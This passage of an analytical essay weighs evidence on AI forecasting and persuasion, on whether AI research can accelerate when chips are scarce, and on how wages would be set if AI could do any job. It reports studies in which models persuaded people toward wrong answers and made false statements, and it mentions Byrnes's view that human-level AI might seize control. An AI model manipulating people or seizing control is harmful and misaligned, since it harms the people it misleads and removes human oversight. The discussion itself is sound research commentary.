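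AI did better still in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots. AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places in September 2026, the first time an AI had won. A year earlier, a bot run by Metaculus had come 37th out of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. De Neufville (2026) wrote in August, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, that he had changed his mind since 2025, when he thought language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

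The Cup is weaker evidence than the match between teams, because the winner of a large contest is usually lucky as well as good. The two results are also compatible, because a few excellent bots can win a contest even if bots in general are no better than professionals, and combining the professionals' forecasts cancels some of their individual mistakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor's theory predicts a tie, since two teams near the limit set by chance should get similar scores. But the bots would also have tied if they were improving steadily and happened to reach human level in 2026. The match can't yet distinguish between these explanations. With 99 questions, the 95% confidence interval in spring ran from the bots being 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead, so they could have had a real advantage too small for the match to detect. Narrowing the interval to one point either way would take about 1,300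 questions.

Another test, ForecastBench, gave a similar but disputed result. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems might simply be copying betting markets. When the institute had shown GPT-4.5 the market prices, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them.

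Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. None had clearly beaten the market price after a correction for the number of comparisons. A bot called Cassi and the median superforecaster came closest. This is some support for a limit near the best human level, because markets, people and machines all seem to reach similar accuracy. But their forecasts also draw on much the same news, so a system with information the others lacked might still beat them all.

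The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* says that the predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been falsified or soon will be. It is too early to call the forecasting prediction false, because no AI team has yet beaten a team of trained people by a meaningful margin. But the bots have closed nearly all of a large gap in a year, and a clear win in the next few seasons would refute the prediction.

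### Persuasion

Persuasion is harder to test because researchers can't ethically ask people to seriously harm themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that experiments usually measure opinions, which people can change without giving anything up, or small sacrifices such as giving a £20 bonus to charity, though people often give to charity anyway.

In a 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, people took a quiz that paid a bonus for correct answers, while a persuader tried to steer them towards a particular answer. The persuader was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who was also paid for success. Quiz-takers chose the answer the model argued for about 68% of the time, compared with about 60% for the human persuaders. The model was also more persuasive than the people when it argued for wrong answers, which cost the quiz-takers money.

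That is a real advantage over ordinary people, but the human persuaders were online participants without special training, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction concerns trained ones. The people being persuaded also didn't know they were acting against their interests. It is much easier to talk someone into a wrong answer about geography than into handing over their savings when they understand what they are doing.

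Other evidence makes it hard to believe that the models of 2025 were already at a limit. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that extra training could make a model up to 51% more persuasive on political issues. The most persuasive models also tended to make more false statements. People still lose nothing by changing a political opinion in a survey, so the study doesn't refute the prediction either.

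### Are most tasks like chess?

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argues that "most tasks aren't like chess". He divides the limits on human ability into three kinds: computing power, as in chess; knowledge, as in medical research; and limits inherent in the task itself, as in writing.

Research mathematics is now much like chess, in that proofs are hard to find, computers can check them, and more computation helps. Much of programming has become similar. The thesis could still hold for most jobs, because few of them consist of finding answers that a computer can check. But the tasks where machines can go well beyond human level include some of the most prestigious intellectual work, and the essay gave readers little reason to expect this.

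Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI can be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people using AI. It is hard to see what result could disprove this, because a person with a chess program can always do at least as well as the program by playing its moves, while adding nothing. When OpenAI's model solved a problem from a single prompt, the human contribution was mostly choosing the problem.

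### Where people are still ahead

AI is still bad at choosing worthwhile problems. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed these more open-ended tests and said the results didn't surprise him.

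The gap in test design seems to be closing. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below" it. A design can get a borderline pass even if no researcher would actually use it. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish because people have to judge each attempt and don't always agree.

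Training methods may explain why judgment lags behind. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answers, as it can in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in those two fields. Progress on other work may not have sped up nearly as much.

AI models also do worse on real jobs than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons observed inside OpenAI and Google with those that other people had projected from benchmark scores. At 80% reliability, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. At OpenAI, a model with a projected horizon of 33 hours would reliably manage only tasks of about an hour.

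Some of that difference may come from which people the AI is compared with. Suppose a contractor who is new to a project needs five hours for a repair that an experienced employee does in one. The same success by an AI then counts as five hours on METR's scale and one hour on the company's. But that is unlikely to explain a factor of 33. METR also finds that agents do worse on messy tasks, and that their scores are substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it. OpenAI's internal horizon grew between June and October 2026, but much more slowly than projected.

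## Can AI research speed up when computing power is scarce?

AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones. If better AI speeds up research, and that research produces better AI sooner, progress could keep accelerating. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now often discuss a narrower case, the software intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates even though the numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed.

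It isn't obvious that AI research could speed up when computing power is scarce, because the research consists largely of trying things out. A new training method may look convincing on paper and then fail, so researchers have to train a model with it and compare the results. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and only 10% into final training runs. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a laboratory with a fixed supply has to divide it between running those systems and running experiments.

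### How far can thought replace experiments?

The CES formula turns the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiments into a speed limit. Let Y be the speed at which algorithms improve, L research labour and K computing power for experiments, with a weight of one half on each:

Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If Y, K and L all equal 1 today and K stays at 1 while L grows, a negative ρ makes L^ρ shrink towards zero, so Y approaches (½)^(1/ρ). With a ρ of −0.2, this limit is 2⁵, so even unlimited research labour could make progress at most 32 times as fast. With a ρ of −0.5, the limit is 2², or 4 times today's pace.

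| ρ | σ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | With a million times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |

These limits apply to how fast AI improves, not to how capable it can become. A laboratory that reached a limit of 4 would still improve its AI four times as fast as today, at least until good ideas got harder to find.

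The limit depends on the equal weights as well as on ρ. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the weights should match its spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model. Giving compute a weight of two thirds lowers the limit from 32 to 7.6 when ρ is −0.2, and from 4 to 2.25 when ρ is −0.5.

### Epoch AI and Forethought on the bottleneck

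Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues for a strong bottleneck. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it borrowed one from US manufacturing, where σ between labour and capital is about 0.7. With equal weights, a σ of 0.7 would limit progress to about five times its present speed. Epoch AI expected a software explosion to end before AI became even ten times more efficient.

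Epoch AI also noted that the computing power used for AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software were both growing three- to fourfold a year, faster than in other kinds of software, which suggests that experiments matter. It added that scientists have long automated parts of their work, with code libraries and laboratory equipment, without causing a surge in discoveries. Epoch AI admitted that all this evidence was of low quality, and it didn't rule out a σ of 1 or more.

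In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson replied that estimates from the wider economy are a poor guide to AI research. The studies behind them typically cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas a software explosion would multiply research labour thousands or millions of times. They also measure the effect of adding workers of the same ability, not cleverer or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median guess was six times, which already exceeds the limit of five.

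Davidson also expects any bottleneck to ease over time. A restaurant that gets forty more cooks but no more ovens can't serve many more dinners that evening, but within a few months it could switch to salads and cold noodles. Economists find higher values of σ over longer periods, and Davidson thinks AI researchers could reorganise their work within days or weeks, for example by running smaller experiments and stopping hopeless ones early.

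Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. When AI becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic would answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and better algorithms don't increase the number of those. Davidson replies that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the world's capacity for such experiments shrank, as the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips.

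Davidson is right to distrust the formula so far outside the data, but it might err in either direction, and the real limit could be tighter than it predicts. He also argues that no strict limit could exist, because enough AI researchers could in principle do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads. This argument is weak, since these researchers would need chips too and would use far more computation on each sum than the experiment itself. Much of his case depends on his judgement, after talking to people in the field, that a limit below ten times today's speed is implausible. He thought ρ most likely lay between −0.2 and 0, and gave a 10–40% chance that effective compute for training would grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

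### What four laboratories bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated σ from how the companies' computing power per researcher changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing.

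Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways. When they counted raw computing power, they got 2.58 (standard error 0.34). That would make labour and compute good substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not prevent an intelligence explosion. When they instead counted near-frontier experiments (research compute divided by the compute the company used to train its models), they got −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

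The same facts can support both answers. Suppose the price of computing halves relative to wages, and a company responds by using six times as much of it per researcher. Computing looks like an excellent substitute for labour. But suppose the company's training runs have also become six times larger. It can now run only as many near-frontier experiments per researcher as before, and each costs three times as much relative to wages (six times the computing at half the price). The company keeps paying for them anyway, which suggests that it can't do without them.

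The answer therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the models. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. They have better data for the first, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed their estimate. It changed the estimate completely. The MIT experiments described earlier also support the second version, since the largest gains may not show up in small models.

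Both estimates are shaky because Whitfill and Wu relied on a single report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. The assumption would do no harm if the true ratio were different but constant. But it also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which the second version is supposed to measure. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute went into experiments implies a very different ratio, though it may use a different definition of research.

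The first estimate of σ fell a good deal, from above 1 to 0.89, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing in another way. In their model, a σ below 1 rules out an explosion unless each discovery makes later ones so much easier that human researchers alone could set one off, which they find fairly implausible. But with equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would still let progress become more than 300 times as fast, which could change the world very quickly even without an explosion in the mathematical sense.

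### When many researchers work at once

Even with plenty of computing power, a thousand researchers won't make a thousand times the progress of one. Some will have the same idea, and all will spend time keeping up with each other's results. Economists represent this penalty with an exponent, λ (lambda), which is at most 1. Progress grows in proportion to research effort raised to the power λ, so if λ is 0.5, a hundred times the effort brings ten times the progress. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the penalty applies in addition to any limit from compute. A λ of 0.5 would reduce a limit of 32 to 5.7, and a limit of 4 to 2.

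Identical copies of an AI tend to think of the same things, so they might suffer more from this penalty than people do. But they can also share what they learn, so they might suffer less. A laboratory could avoid much of the penalty by running fewer copies at higher speed, though those copies would spend more of their time waiting for experiments.

Studies of past progress usually can't separate λ from the rate at which ideas get harder to find, so they measure the combined return, which is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. Progress then accelerates if the combined return is above 1, because the larger workforce more than makes up for the harder problems, and slows down if it is below 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence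 Explosion* lists published central estimates including 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models, with wide margins of error.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Calculations like that one treat research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability*, Karthik Tadepalli finds this implausible, because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing can do on tasks AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all, which he writes as α (alpha).

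Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks and becomes so cheap that its labour is practically unlimited. People still have to do the other 10%, and total research can't exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is what people could achieve alone and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between different research tasks. If σ is 0.5, the limit is 1/0.1², or 100 times the human level. One factor of ten arises because people move to the remaining tasks, so each of these gets ten times as much human attention. The other arises because only a tenth as many tasks can still hold up the work. If AI could do 99% of the tasks, the limit would be 10,000.

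Getting near the limit takes a great deal of AI labour. In the 90% case, AI labour equal to 81 human workforces raises research to 50 times the human level, and labour equal to a thousand raises it to about 93 times.

If AI stopped improving in ability and α stayed at 90%, developers could make it cheaper and run more of it, but research capacity would never pass 100 times the human level. Progress would speed up for a while, then slow down as ideas kept getting harder to find. Each year could still bring decades' worth of research if experiments could be run fast enough.

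The result also depends on the level at which AI stops improving. If it stopped at the level of the median person, α might be small and the limit quite low. If it matched the best expert at every research task, α would reach 100% and this limit would disappear. The number of AI researchers could then grow as fast as efficiency allowed, although none of them would become any cleverer. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls this a labour explosion.

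Greater capability isn't enough by itself either. If AI learns new tasks but doesn't become more efficient, the same chips provide the same total amount of AI labour, which has to be spread over more tasks. An explosion in Tadepalli's model therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough.

He estimates that AI of a given performance needs about 2.5 times less computing each year, while research staff at the leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these two rates is 1.07, barely above the 1 that an explosion requires. The figure for capability is 3.45, well above its own threshold. He bases it on METR's time horizons, calculating that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. When he varied all the inputs over plausible ranges, 49% of his simulations ended in an explosion.

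Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not a probability. His model leaves out experimental compute, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips for experiments would stop an explosion. The estimates of efficiency also disagree by a factor of ten. If he had used only the MIT figure for improvements that help at any scale, about 9% a year, the ratio would have been roughly 0.1. When he converts time horizons into a share of tasks, he also assumes that AI fails at research tasks because they are long. If AI fails because the tasks require good judgement, longer horizons in programming will automate less of the remaining work than he calculates.

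### How long each round takes

In many economic models of the loop, AI's ability becomes infinite on a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, but a model can still be useful if it matches reality for a while. He shows that such growth requires the time it takes to go once around the loop, which he calls the generation time, to shrink towards zero. The models usually leave this quantity out.

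Ord's example comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers doubling the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year and the third six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

Now suppose no round can take less than a month. The first five rounds take 46.5 months, and after that the speed doubles once a month. Progress is still very fast, but its speed never becomes infinite.

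Larger improvements in each round can't change this. Even if every round squared the AI's ability, that ability would still be finite after a finite number of rounds. The rounds must also get shorter quickly enough. Rounds of 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on shorten too slowly, because their total length grows without limit.

Scarce chips make it harder to shorten the rounds. A training run of 9 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly smaller than GPT-6 Astra's, takes 104 days on chips that deliver 10²⁰ useful operations a second. If better algorithms cut the computation needed by two thirds, the developer could train an equally good model in 35 days, or use the full 104 days to train a better one. With a fixed supply of chips, the more it shortens the run, the less it can improve the model.

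Some loops are much quicker. An AI can take only seconds to rewrite the software that organises its work, but Ord expects such improvements to run out soon if the underlying model stays the same.

He thinks it quite plausible that progress would accelerate as machines took over the work and rounds got shorter, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off. He doesn't find this reassuring, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into every year.

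### What AI contributes now

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that research done by AI probably explained most of the acceleration. METR had seen no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up.

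Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that this rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, but not a bottleneck that appears somewhat later. How much it rules out depends on the weights in the formula. With equal weights, Epoch AI's σ of 0.7 allows at most a fivefold speed-up, so a doubling is well below the limit. With two thirds of the weight on compute, the limit is about 2.6 times, and a doubling would take about 31 times as much research labour. If extra labour alone made progress three times as fast, the formula with those weights would be wrong.

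However, Anthropic has been adding computing power rapidly, so its experience can't show what would happen at a laboratory whose supply of chips had stopped growing.

AI labour may not explain all of the acceleration either. Davidson thinks some of it came from reinforcement learning, which made progress easier no matter who was doing the research. Epoch AI found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without external tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

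Cunningham and colleagues collect the companies' own figures for 2026, which are larger and harder to interpret. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter as in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, whereas technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. At OpenAI, the share of research compute that goes to running AI for internal coding rose a hundredfold in six months. OpenAI evidently thinks this AI labour is worth chips that could have run experiments.

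Cunningham and colleagues also estimate that, for the loop to keep accelerating without more chips or people, each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. The staff's estimate of a fourfold gain in productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues think is probably too high, works out to about 9% a point. At 15% a point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

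The loop may be getting stronger, since recent models help researchers far more than early ones did. But Ord cautions that returns measured over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because they may change later. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves one part of the work until little improvement is left to make. For example, if code already runs at 50% of the hardware's maximum speed, AI can at most double its speed.

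To keep the loop going, AI would also have to improve the parts of research that depend on judgement. In a comparison that Anthropic published, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. But choosing the next step in someone else's project may be much easier than deciding what the project should be. Newsroom America gives deciding on a project as an example of work that is hard to teach by reinforcement learning.

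## What would set wages if AI could do any person's work?

If AI came to do every job as well as a person and then got no better, wages would depend on what the AI cost to run. Every copy would need chips, and while chips were scarce, those used for one job couldn't be used for another. An employer who hired a person would save the cost of those chips, so a worker could charge up to that amount. If running the AI cost nothing, employers would have no reason to pay people anything.

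Chips would be very scarce at first. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10²² operations a second. Carlsmith estimates that matching a human brain takes about 10¹⁵, so that capacity could run about ten million AI workers. Because they could work around the clock, they might do the jobs of about 40 million people, roughly 1% of the world's workforce. If capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, AI workers could do everyone's job within about five years.

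### Paying people for the compute they save

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where this leads in the long run. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and sits on an advisory council for Anthropic. In his model, people and computers can both do any kind of work, and the total amount they do is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the number of people doing it, Q is the compute used for it, and α is the compute needed to replace one person. If replacing a bookkeeper takes 5 units of compute, then 30 bookkeepers and 100 units do the work of 50 bookkeepers.

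Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do everything, so every α is finite, and that the world's supply of compute grows without limit. Another assumption is that each α settles at a final value, so the computation AI needs for the same work stops falling.

He then divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. If the amount of bottleneck work doesn't increase, economic growth stops or the price of that work rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, delivering goods and doing science. People value supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality, design and perhaps academic economics, but the economy can grow forever without more of it.

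AI ends up doing bottleneck work of every kind. Restrepo's slides, *We Wont Be Missed*, consider a world in which AI bakes the bread and people make the wine. As compute grows, there is more and more bread but no more wine, so an extra bottle becomes ever more valuable. Sooner or later it is worth more than the compute needed to make it, and AI starts making wine too. People can carry on making wine alongside it, but an hour of their work is now worth exactly the compute it saves. If all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes

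Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is now all the world's compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all the workers, and A is the output from one more unit of compute. People add to output in the same way as extra chips.

Each worker earns the cost of the compute needed to replace her. If she can do several kinds of work, she earns most from the one that takes the most compute. Suppose a unit of compute costs $4 an hour, and replacing her takes 2 units as a bookkeeper but 6 as a plumber. She can earn $8 an hour as a bookkeeper or $24 as a plumber, regardless of which job she finds harder.

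Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but it pays less than the cost of replacing the worker. Suppose replacing a potter would take $20 of compute an hour, but there are so many potters that they earn only $14 an hour. No firm would automate pottery at that wage. Firms would automate it if potters' pay rose above $20, so potters can keep their jobs but can never earn more than $20 an hour.

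Wages therefore stop rising even as the economy grows. If there are a million workers and replacing each one would take one unit of compute, workers receive half of all income when the world has a million units. When it has 99 million, they receive 1%, although each earns as much as before. As compute grows, labour's share of income approaches zero, and nearly all income goes to the owners of compute.

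Bara argues that workers would keep a larger share of income if physical work proved much harder to automate than cognitive work. In his example, each kind of work accounts for half of income, and replacing a person takes ten million times as much compute in physical work as in cognitive work. AI takes over the cognitive half after about 12 years and the physical half after 92, so workers earn half of all income for the 80 years in between. But Bara assumes that compute grows by only 22% a year. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, the 80 years would shrink to less than 18. Workers could keep their half permanently only if AI never learned some essential physical job, which would mean it hadn't reached human level at everything.

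### Slow and sudden transitions

Restrepo describes two ways the economy could get there, depending on whether compute or technology is the tighter limit.

If compute is the limit, developers know how to automate a job long before there are enough chips to spare for it. Suppose translators earn $30 an hour and AI can translate, but the chips needed to replace one translator would produce $60 an hour of value in drug research. Firms then use the chips for drug research, and translators keep their jobs. As the supply of chips grows, the value of using that many more chips elsewhere falls, and when it reaches $30 an hour, firms begin to use AI for translation. Translators' pay then falls gradually while they move to other work. In Restrepo's model, total wages rise throughout this transition, even though some workers' pay falls for a time.

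If technology is the limit, chips are plentiful but nobody yet knows how to automate the job. Translators might earn $30 an hour, or far more, because nothing else can do their work. When someone finds a way to do it with $2 of compute an hour, translators' pay immediately drops to $2 an hour, unless they can do other work that AI still can't do. Workers whose jobs are automated last can earn a large premium until then.

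The real path could mix the two. In 2026, chips are in short supply, and developers also haven't worked out how to make AI good at choosing research problems.

### From chip rents to wages

Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, turns the same idea into a formula that takes ordinary prices:

W ≤ λ × k × r

Suppose it takes λ AI workers to match one person, each AI worker needs k chips, and each chip rents for r an hour. (This λ is unrelated to the penalty for crowded research.) Matching a person with AI then costs λ × k × r an hour. Firms use only AI if a person's hourly wage, W, is higher than that, only people if it is lower, and both only if the two are equal. Zhu calls this the compute-anchored wage bound.

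Suppose a chip rents for $3 an hour and each AI worker needs two chips. The AI's work is as good as a person's but takes twice as long, so λ is 2. The most a person can earn is 2 × 2 × $3, or $12 an hour. If the cost of running an AI worker then falls fourfold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues use, it falls 256-fold in four years, and the most a person can earn falls to about 5 cents an hour.

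In Restrepo's model this decline would eventually stop, because the compute needed to replace a worker settles at a final value. Zhu expects k to keep falling, which takes the wage limit towards zero unless hardware or the models stop improving. A ceiling on ability alone wouldn't prevent this, since an AI can become cheaper to run without becoming more capable.

At 2024 and 2025 prices, Zhu puts the limit at $1 to $10 an hour for work that needs a leading model and 5 to 20 cents for work a small model can do. Paralegals who review contracts, Zhu's main example, still earn far more than this, so AI evidently can't yet do their whole job. Zhu's figures for λ are also weak, because they come from studies of how much faster people work with AI's help, which don't measure how many AIs it takes to replace a person.

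If this limit on wages does apply, a tax on compute would raise it, and a public supply of cheap computing would lower it.

### When demand pushes rents up

The 5-cent figure assumes that chip rents don't rise. Suppose instead that better algorithms cut the number of chips an AI worker needs to a third each year, while demand doubles rents each year. After four years, an AI worker would need only a fortieth of a chip, but a chip would rent for $48 an hour, and the wage limit would be about $2.40. If rents tripled each year, they would reach $243, and the limit would still be $12.

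Somebody might pay $243 for an hour of the chip's time. The chip could run about 40 AI workers, each doing half as much as a person, so it would produce $243 of work an hour if an hour of human work were still worth $12. But with so many AI workers available, an hour of work might be worth much less.

Rents for AI chips did rise during 2026. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* ("AI chip shortage makes even Nvidia's old H100 scarce; rents up 22%"), reports that Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, cost $3.28 an hour to rent in September, 22% more than a month earlier. Companies that couldn't get newer chips were renting old ones. Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* ("The AI bubble is holding firm"), reports that rents for the newer B200 rose from $6.38 to $8.92 on one index and from $5.52 to $6.62 on another in the three months to early December. But The Information's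 *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus, so the shortage may be easing in parts of the market.

Higher chip rents don't necessarily protect workers. An employer compares a worker's wage with the price of the AI service, and that price can fall while chips get more expensive, as long as algorithms improve quickly or AI companies accept losses. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that the price of AI output plunged in 2026 while rents were rising, which he attributes to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

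### Comparative advantage

*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) gives the best-known argument that scarce compute could keep people in good jobs. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, accepts that AI may become better than people at everything. But people would still have a comparative advantage in some work, meaning they would give up less than AI would by spending an hour on it. His example compares what a doctor and an AI with a fixed amount of compute can produce in an hour. The first three figures below are his, and the $50 is only for illustration.

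| | Medical appointments | Electrical engineering |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Human doctor | $200 | $50 |

The AI is five times as productive as the doctor in medicine (under a human-level ceiling, we can suppose that it works five times as fast). But in an hour spent on medicine, it could have produced $2,000 of engineering. Together they produce $2,200 an hour if the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees patients, compared with $1,050 if they swap. A clinic would have to pay $2,000 to rent the compute for an hour, which would produce only $1,000 of medicine, so it hires the doctor.

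Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* (2026) makes a similar case and predicts that people will specialise in judgment, physical presence and improvisation. If AI were as good as people at those too, comparative advantage would still give people some work, but it might be work of other kinds.

The doctor's pay depends on the rent of compute. If compute eventually becomes so plentiful that its rent falls below $1,000 an hour, AI medicine becomes profitable, and competition drives down the price of appointments. Because the AI does five times as much as the doctor, she can then charge at most a fifth of the rent.

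| Rent of the compute for an hour | The doctor's hourly pay |
|---|---|
| $2,000 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $200 |
| $100 | $20 |
| $1 | 20 cents |

This is Zhu's bound with a λ of one fifth. Comparative advantage determines which job the doctor should do, but the price of renting compute limits what she earns from it.

Restrepo adds that in trade theory, both sides need not specialise. When a large country trades with a small one, the large country may produce both goods and set their relative prices. In this analogy, AI is the large country, so human doctors might work alongside AI doctors and earn what it would cost to have AI do the same work.

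### Can chip factories keep up with demand?

Readers told Smith that compute would become too cheap for his argument to matter. He replied that no amount of compute would be enough, because more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more from AI, which raises the value of compute in its best uses. He suggested that people who earn $10 million a year would readily pay $2,000 to see a doctor.

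Steven Byrnes, who argued that human-level thought could run on a gaming PC, thinks this describes only half of the market. He sets out three principles that each have plenty of history behind them but can't all survive human-level AI:

1. Skilled workers don't run out of valuable things to do, so adding more of them needn't make their labour cheap. If AI is like skilled labour, its price stays high.
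2. When demand for a manufactured good rises, companies build more factories and the price falls back towards the cost of production. If AI is like a manufactured good, its price ends up low.
3. The world economy doesn't grow explosively, by more than 100% a year.

If the first two principles are true, a chip earns far more than it costs to make, so companies build more chips. There is valuable work for those chips too, so companies build still more, and the economy grows explosively, which contradicts the third principle. The third principle can hold only if AI runs out of valuable work or factories can't expand.

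The earlier example shows how strong the incentive to build more chips would be. If a chip and its share of the data centre cost $50,000, a rent of $3 an hour pays that back in almost two years, while a rent of $243 an hour does so in nine days. At the higher rent, manufacturers would make as many chips as they could, so the rent could last only if they were physically unable to make more.

Smith thinks compute might have bottlenecks of its own, and he cites Rock's law, which holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. But each new generation of factories has also produced far more computation, so the cost of a given amount of computation has kept falling. Rising factory costs are a better reason to expect few chipmakers than to expect expensive compute.

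Byrnes says the wage depends on whether demand or supply grows faster at any given time. He expects supply to grow faster, and guesses that an AI able to do what ambitious adults do would cost well under 10 cents an hour. That guess depends on his low estimate of the computation in a brain, so it could be off by a large factor, but even a hundred times his figure would be under $10 an hour. He also thinks such AI would more likely seize control than compete for jobs, which would make wages irrelevant.

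### Food, land and energy

Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't become poorer. A representative group of them could always set up a zone without AI and go on producing as they did before. In a competitive economy, this move can't increase total output, so the group must already produce, and therefore earn, at least as much outside the zone as it would produce inside.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the 5-cent wage. If every product required only labour and compute, prices would fall along with wages. A barber earning 5 cents an hour could still buy an hour of someone else's time for about 5 cents.

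But the zone would need fields and electricity. Suppose a hectare earns $1,000 a year growing wheat, or $50,000 under solar panels that supply a data centre. The owner will choose the panels, and food will get more expensive even as haircuts get cheaper. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails when resources other than labour and compute are scarce, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that the combined income from wages and land would still rise, but a worker who owns no land might not share in the gain.

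Smith considers this the real economic danger. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, and their feed got cheaper. But the city land used for stables and the time people spent looking after horses became more valuable in other uses. Markets can also direct resources away from people. Farming companies take most of the water from the Colorado River, which has sometimes left nearby households short.

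When Smith republished his essay in 2026, he added that it is an argument for limiting the energy and land that data centres can use. Such a limit would help workers by keeping food affordable and compute scarce. It would also give up much of the wealth that he expects will pay for $2,000 appointments.

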